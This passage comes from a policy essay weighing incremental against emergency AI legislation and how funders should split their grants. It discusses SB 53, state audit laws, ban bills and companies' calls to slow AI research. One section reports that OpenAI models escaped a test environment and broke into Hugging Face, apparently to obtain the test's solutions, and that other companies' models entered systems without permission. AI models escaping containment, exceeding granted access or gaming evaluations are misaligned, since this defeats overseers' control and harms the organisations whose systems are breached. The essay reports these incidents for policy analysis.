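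Critics reply that an office may learn little beyond how to process paperwork, since reading risk reports doesn't teach anyone how to shut down a data centre. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy for its own use. He doubts that any law could describe a risk report precisely enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it.

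This reply is an argument for choosing small laws carefully. A register of advanced chips or a budget for government engineers would help officials carry out a shutdown, while a duty to publish summaries might not. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests using bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, to fund the office most likely to regulate AI. People who want emergency powers have as much reason to support this incremental step as people who don't.

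### Is a bad early law worse than none?

Congress seldom reopens a major statute, so a mistake in the first federal AI law could last for decades. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how such a mistake might happen. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If a court agreed, companies could face forced dissolution for selling products people use every day.

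A ban could use a narrower definition. The one in Alex Sobel's British bill is a system that could disempower state authorities, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. A regulator would still have to decide whether a system could do that before it did.

Mild laws can do lasting damage too. A federal law that required only disclosure but overrode stricter state laws would make a low standard permanent. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to pass a harsher measure, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws with no federal rules in their place. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the freeze because AI was moving too fast. He still argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. An advocacy group that accepted a federal override in exchange for a reporting law could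 keep states from adopting emergency measures later.

The consequences of waiting can also be irreversible. Congress can write an expiry date into a pause, but it can't recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a company has published them. The risk of bad drafting is therefore a better argument for temporary measures and careful definitions than for mild policy. It is also a reason to pay people to draft emergency laws before anyone needs them.

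### Do drastic demands divide the parties?

An issue identified with one party can stall whenever the other holds power. The main sponsors of the American ban bill are progressives, and President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the AI safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes Illinois's audit law as bipartisan.

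But support for drastic measures is less partisan than the bill's sponsorship suggests. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held an assembly in Washington at which Sanders called for a ban. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers. Speaking at the same event as Sanders doesn't mean they endorsed his bill, but Republicans had voiced alarm well before then. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Dusty Johnson said anybody who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

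A mild demand doesn't guarantee the president's signature either. Wiblin describes Trump as opposed to any binding AI regulation. He counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 House Democrats in the new Congress following the November midterms. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

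With these numbers, measures with broad support are more likely to pass, but they aren't always mild. Wiblin thinks some proposals could win 70 or more votes in the Senate, and his examples of popular measures include protecting models from Chinese theft and tightening export controls on chips. He says emergency shutdown powers may be popular too. But he thinks a law strict enough to slow the AI race wouldn't currently get enough votes to override a veto unless its supporters weakened it until it did little good. A funder who agrees could reasonably prefer the popular measures for now.

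### How does the best mix depend on time?

Uncertainty about the danger can justify research and flexible rules, because they remain useful under many outcomes. Open Philanthropy gave this kind of reason for funding talent and basic knowledge. But the danger could also come soon. According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of human extinction.

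Legislatures are slow even when they agree. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. For example, Illinois legislators introduced SB 315 in January 2025, and the state Senate passed it 16 months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill's audit requirement begins in January 2028, almost three years after it was introduced.

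Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, that could happen before Illinois requires any audits.

A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the danger comes either in three years or in ten. A funder can pay for incremental work, such as reporting laws and audits, or for emergency work, such as drafting a shutdown law and campaigning for a pause. If all the money went to one kind of work, it would do this much good, in invented units:

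| | Danger in three years | Danger in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental work | 1 | 9 |
| Emergency work | 5 | 3 |

If the chance of the three-year scenario is 30%, incremental work has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6, and emergency work has 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. The funder shouldn't put everything into the better option, though, because the first grants in each area usually achieve more than the last. If four times the money does only twice the good, the best split is proportional to the squares of the expected values, 43.6 to 13.0, so emergency work should get about 23% of the budget.

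| Chance that the danger comes in three years | Expected value, incremental | Expected value, emergency | Best share for emergency work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 30% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 23% |
| 60% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.8 | 88% |

In this model, a funder who thinks the short timeline unlikely should still spend something on emergency work. But the right amount depends just as much on how much that work would achieve. If the funder expects it to achieve half as much in both scenarios, the best share to spend on it at a 60% chance falls from 50% to 20%. Two honest funders who agree about timing can therefore make very different grants.

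We can also use the model to check a funder's reasons. When a funder comes to expect the danger sooner, the share it spends on emergency work should rise, unless it has also become more pessimistic about what that work can achieve. Coefficient Giving now takes short timelines more seriously, so we would expect its policy grants to shift toward emergency work.

Defenders of incremental policy can answer that drastic measures are often even slower. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians and over 70 organisations called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, the British prime minister was still only proposing a global pact. Reporting rules could start within months, while treaties take years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI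 researcher, wants a disclosure rule to serve as an early warning system. The law would require developers to post information about their training runs in a public database that outsiders could watch in real time.

Emergency work has the advantage in the three-year scenario mainly if a shock makes legislators act much faster than usual. The Center for AI Policy prepared its bill for such a shock, and Wiblin expects one. He thinks politicians could then be 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He would still like some people to keep improving policy now, partly because they would gain experience and relationships they could use then. If no shock comes, or it comes too late to matter, much of the preparation will be wasted.

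### What could the new laws do in an emergency?

The break-ins of summer 2026 tested California's law months after it took effect. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models escaped their test environment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's solutions. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a break-in at another company.

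Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law's definition of a reportable incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but OpenAI's models had broken into computers without physically hurting anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53, called the failure to cover the hack a mistake. This is the clearest evidence in the record that moderating a demand can have a downside. It doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, since a company can write a safety plan, pass an audit and still misconfigure a test.

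The gap may not last long. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and testing. Engadget says OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, although that date fits SB 1047 better. Either way, a company that had resisted regulation was asking for more of it, and the existing law gave legislators something to amend.

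New York's and Illinois's laws could not help last summer because neither takes effect until January 2027. The table compares their powers and the European Union's with California's.

| Law | What it could contribute in an emergency | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours; protection for whistleblowers | Narrow definition of an incident; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
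| New York, RAISE Act | Information from developers, much as in California | No outside audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar information, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Audits come once a year; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act | Power to evaluate a general-purpose model and to restrict or withdraw it from the European market | Cannot withdraw a model from the rest of the world |

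Illinois's fines, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are small for the companies concerned. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of that. An auditor might find weak security months before anything goes wrong, which could prevent an emergency. But neither a yearly audit nor a fine would stop a crisis that unfolds over a weekend.

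The European Commission has the most useful power of the four because it could keep a dangerous model off a large market, and that threat might influence a company anywhere. But the OpenAI hack happened during internal testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Taking a product off the European market would not stop an American company from training or testing its successor.

The value of these laws also depends on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. This modest statute could become a much better warning system if the Office of Emergency Services hires people who can investigate incident reports. If the office just files the reports, other states may do the same.

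### What did people inside the companies ask for?

In late July, after OpenAI disclosed the hack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories wanted the option to "buy time", but the statement didn't call for a pause. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they reasoned that a company that slows down alone lets its rivals move ahead.

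Amodei's own demands had grown. In January 2026 he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. He said his view had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed giving the government authority to block unsafe models and having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

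Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But his November proposals are much closer to licensing than to the transparency laws he had favoured ten months earlier. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait of its own. This voluntary action came faster than any law, but a company can reverse it at any time.

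Governments did much less. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the September proposal and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new law in response. A call to slow down can evidently fail even when it is moderate and comes from the head of a leading company. That weakens the claim that advocates for a ban fail because they ask for too much, and it gives incrementalists a reason to doubt that blunt warnings are enough.

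### Who can demand urgency without a grant?

These insiders had salaries, shares and access to journalists, so no foundation could decide whether they spoke. Members of Congress didn't need grants either. Representative Ro Khanna answered Amodei's first essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI's latest model off the market if the company couldn't guarantee its safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Funders therefore don't control who can make urgent demands in public, but they have more influence over who can work full time on drafting the bills and visiting hundreds of congressional offices.

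The July statement also shows that demands can be moderate for reasons unrelated to grants. Its signatories disagreed with one another. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the tools for governing AI wouldn't become excessive, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design them voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than panic. A stronger text would probably have lost some of these signatories. Policy groups that build broad coalitions face the same problem, regardless of who funds them.

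Employers, like funders, can restrain people. A researcher who calls for a halt may risk losing a job and valuable shares. Still, the Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind among the employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause their employers' most advanced work. Scholz said he wasn't speaking for his company.

Company leaders who warn of danger may not be acting against their own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the essay, two weeks after the company went public. They had fallen the week before, so the rise may have been unrelated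 to the essay. Still, Amodei's proposals would leave Anthropic in business, while a permanent ban on superintelligence might not. A chief executive's preference for slowing down over stopping is therefore weak evidence that slowing down is the better policy.

### Did funded groups ask for more afterwards?

In July 2026 Encode, which had campaigned for SB 1047, and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the employees' statement on international tools for slowing AI research. Such tools go further than a state law on safety plans. But Encode is backed by Jaan Tallinn, who already favoured speed limits on AI, so its shift doesn't show what a more cautious funder would tolerate.

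*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes the stronger accusation that a network of donors, charities and researchers planned the summer's calls for a slowdown. It notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. The timing suggests that Coxon had prepared his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. Most of the article's other evidence is friendships, former jobs, donations and old forum accounts. None of it shows that a funder told anyone to demand a slowdown, and the hacks that prompted the demands were real.

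The article identifies Coefficient Giving as the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast carried Wiblin's argument that small measures won't be enough and that the AI race has to slow down. Another Coefficient Giving grantee, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack with the research group METR. So the biggest funder supported one organisation that broadcast a call for urgent action and another that supplied evidence for it. But neither is mainly a lobbying group, and Wiblin was giving his own opinion.

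The Future of Life Institute and other groups had made severe demands before the hacks. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

To separate the effect of the hacks from the effect of funding, we would need to compare groups that had different funders but had all asked for reporting rules or audits before July 2026. The hacks gave all of them the same reason to ask for more. If groups with cautious funders moved as far and as fast as those with bolder funders, funding probably wasn't holding them back. If the groups with cautious funders still asked only for disclosure after Anthropic's chief executive had asked for the power to block models, self-censorship would be a more plausible explanation, though some might still have thought disclosure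 was the best they could get.
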